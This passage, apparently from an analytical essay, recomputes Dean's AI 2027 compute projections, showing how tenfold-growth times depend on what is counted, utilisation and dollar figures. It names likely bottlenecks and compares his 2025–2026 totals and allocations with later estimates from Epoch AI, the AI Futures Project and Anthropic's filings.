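| Second | 25 | 6.75 (27%) | 0.54 | 5.75 (23%) |
| Third | 30 | 6.6 (22%) | 0.33 | 6.6 (22%) |
| Fourth | 40 | 8.0 (20%) | 0.40 | 8.8 (22%) |
| Year | 115 | 27.35 | 1.87 | 26.55 |

Compute that grows by a factor of g each year takes 1/log₁₀(g) years to grow tenfold. The sums and times below are calculated from Dean's table; he did not publish them.

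| What the count includes | 2026, FLOP | 2027, FLOP | Growth | Time to ten times the 2026 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.3 times | Never |
| All training runs | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 1.7 times | 4.3 years |
| Training runs and synthetic data | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 5.4 × 10²⁸ | 2.2 times | 2.8 years |
| Whole budget | 4 × 10²⁸ | 1.15 × 10²⁹ | 2.9 times | 2.2 years |

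A narrower count can grow faster than a wider one. The company's R&D compute, which is the whole budget minus external deployment and monitoring, grows 3.3-fold and would reach ten times its 2026 level in two years. Experiments grow almost 13-fold and account for about 44 per cent of the growth in R&D compute, more than any other activity. External deployment grows only 1.7-fold.

### Why these times are not forecasts

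The two-year gap between counting training runs and counting the whole budget is a sensitivity test, showing how far a date could move if a forecaster changed only the scope and required a tenfold increase in whatever was being counted. The times aren't forecasts, because FLOPs don't all contribute equally to capability. A FLOP used for monitoring doesn't make the model any better at research, and at Ord's rates a 2.7-fold increase in post-training, if it were all RL, would improve the model only about as much as a 1.4-fold increase in pre-training.

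A yearly total counts only that year's compute, but a model's ability also depends on compute from earlier years. In the scenario, pre-training compute falls by 70 per cent, yet the model still has everything it learned from pre-training in 2026.

Rounding also affects the times. Dean rounds his FLOP totals, so the 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027 become 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, although at his 30 per cent utilisation they would do about 1.7 × 10²⁸. Using his chip numbers directly lengthens the time for training runs from 4.3 to 5 years and the time for the whole budget from 2.2 to 2.3 years.

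Utilisation matters more. Applying Dean's shares to his FLOP totals assumes that every activity uses chips equally well, but in a footnote he estimates utilisation at 35 per cent for pre-training and 20 per cent for post-training. If the shares are shares of chip time, growth in training FLOP falls from 1.7 to 1.4 times a year, because chips move from pre-training to post-training, which uses them less efficiently. A tenfold increase then takes about seven years.

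Measuring the budget in dollars adds another complication because Dean gives two sets of figures. In the table that splits compute by activity, spending grows fourfold, from $30 billion in 2026 to $120 billion in 2027. In his later table of company finances, it grows 2.5-fold, from $40 billion to $100 billion. At these rates, the whole budget would take 1.7 years to grow tenfold in dollars using the first table, or 2.5 years using the second.

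### The bottleneck that each count suggests

Counting only pre-training draws attention to two limits, the supply of text and the size of clusters. Dean thought OpenAI had about 100,000 H100s in one well-connected cluster in 2024 and could not easily have combined chips from different data centres for a larger run. He expected the largest later runs to span perhaps two or three data centres. The 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training projected for 2026 is within the range where Nesov expects natural text to run short.

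Counting all training runs shows that the supply of verified tasks is a likely bottleneck. Post-training uses about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2027, and Dean guesses that the model has 10 trillion active parameters. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, that compute is enough for about 320 trillion tokens, or 320 million rollouts of a million tokens each. If the model attempts each task 16 times on each of ten passes, the company would need two million tasks, nearly 100 times as many as the SWE-rebench project produced. Shorter rollouts would require even more tasks.

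With synthetic data included, the limit may be how much usable data the company can generate. Dean guesses that in 2024 GPT-4o processed 500 trillion tokens, of which about one in 16 survived searching and grading. If better methods let the company keep one in four without lowering quality, the same chips would produce four times as much training data.

The total supply of chips limits the whole budget. Dean expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25 times a year through 2027. He thinks chip production will be limited by high-bandwidth memory and by advanced packaging, which connects that memory closely to the processor. After 2027, he also expects a shortage of silicon wafers to slow production. The leading company's compute grows faster than the world's stock only because its share rises from about 5 to 20 per cent. If its share then stopped rising, its compute would grow at the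 world's rate, and a tenfold increase would take 2.8 years instead of 2.2.

OpenAI's plans also suggest slower growth over a longer period. In an investor memo reported by Kim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, the company said it was planning 30 gigawatts by 2030. To go from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 30 at the end of 2030, its capacity would have to grow 1.7 times a year. If arithmetic per gigawatt improves 1.4 times a year, OpenAI's computing power would grow about 2.4 times a year.

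### From arithmetic to memory bandwidth

To estimate how many AI researchers the company can run, Dean switches from measuring chips by their arithmetic rate to measuring them by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read stored data. Memory usually limits generation more than arithmetic does. He expects the company to have its own inference chips in 2027, each with the arithmetic rate of 100 H100s and the bandwidth of 200. The 6 per cent of compute assigned to research automation in early 2027 is then equivalent to 400,000 H100s in arithmetic, but 800,000 in bandwidth.

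The number of researchers also depends on how fast each one has to work. Dean considers 1,000 of these chips running a model with 10 trillion parameters:

| Arrangement | AI researchers | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip serves 440 researchers | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Each group of ten chips serves ten researchers | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

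The slower arrangement generates about 15 times as many tokens because a chip can use the parameters for hundreds of AI researchers each time it reads them. Neither H100-equivalents nor bandwidth alone is enough to calculate how many AI researchers a company can run.

Arithmetic speed can still be a limit. For early 2027, Dean settles on 300,000 researchers, each generating 230 tokens per second. A model that used all 10 trillion parameters for every token would need 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second by the 2N rule, about three and a half times the chips' peak rate with 16-bit numbers. The plan works only if the chips can calculate faster with lower-precision numbers or the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Dean allows for both.

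### Later estimates of the 2025 and 2026 totals

Dean's total for 2025 was close to a later estimate. He projected that the leading company would use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents during the year. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 390,000 to 1.7 million, which gives an average of about 900,000 if the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate.

Dean's average of 4 million for 2026 is harder to check because the year isn't over. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which implied about fourfold growth in H100-equivalents. OpenAI would then average about 3.8 million H100-equivalents during 2026, close to Dean's figure.

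A participant in the discussion of *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, however, expects OpenAI to have 3 to 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Unlike the 5-to-6-gigawatt forecast for Anthropic, that figure excludes capacity that cloud companies use to serve a developer's models to their own customers. If OpenAI's own capacity reached 3 to 4 gigawatts, and each gigawatt supported 1.4 times as much arithmetic as a year earlier, its average for 2026 would be roughly 2.7 to 3.1 million. Dean's estimate would then be about 30 to 50 per cent too high.

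He underestimated spending by more. His table by activity has $12.5 billion for 2025 and $30 billion for 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's reported cloud spending for 2025 at $16.3 billion, and the company has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Dean's finance table comes closer, with $16 billion and $40 billion. Higher prices explain part of the gap, since the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30 per cent between the start of 2026 and May.

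*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) also found compute growth mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The project's best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. Dean had projected a run of 10²⁷ FLOP ending in May 2025 and another, four times as large, ending in February 2026. A forecaster could therefore have been right about the whole budget but wrong about the largest run.

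Across all its quantitative measures, AI Futures Project put progress at about 65 per cent of the pace in AI 2027. Part of that shortfall came from a lower estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. The project says most of its uncertainty about timelines comes from not knowing how much capability a given amount of compute will produce.

Dean's figures are less consistent with the evidence on how companies divide their compute. He allocated 30 per cent of compute to external deployment in 2025, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. The gap is larger for experiments. For 2024, Dean allocated about 60 per cent of R&D compute to training runs and about 6 per cent to experiments. Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI's final training runs took under 10 per cent of its R&D compute spending that year. Dean's training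 figure includes runs that didn't lead to a released model, which may explain part of the difference. But if experiments already take most of R&D compute, they can't grow 13-fold in a year when the whole budget grows threefold.

His 28 per cent for external deployment in 2026 does fit Anthropic's accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. At most 27 per cent of that went to serving paying customers, and at most another 7 per cent to free access to Claude. Anthropic said customers wanted more compute than it had, so the deployment share might have been higher with more chips.

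Anthropic's accounts also show actual spending growing at different rates across categories. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, total spending on compute and infrastructure grew 3.8-fold, while the cost of serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold. Tom's Hardware estimates that spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. The published breakdown doesn't separate pre-training, RL, synthetic data and experiments, so it can't be used to check Dean's narrower counts.
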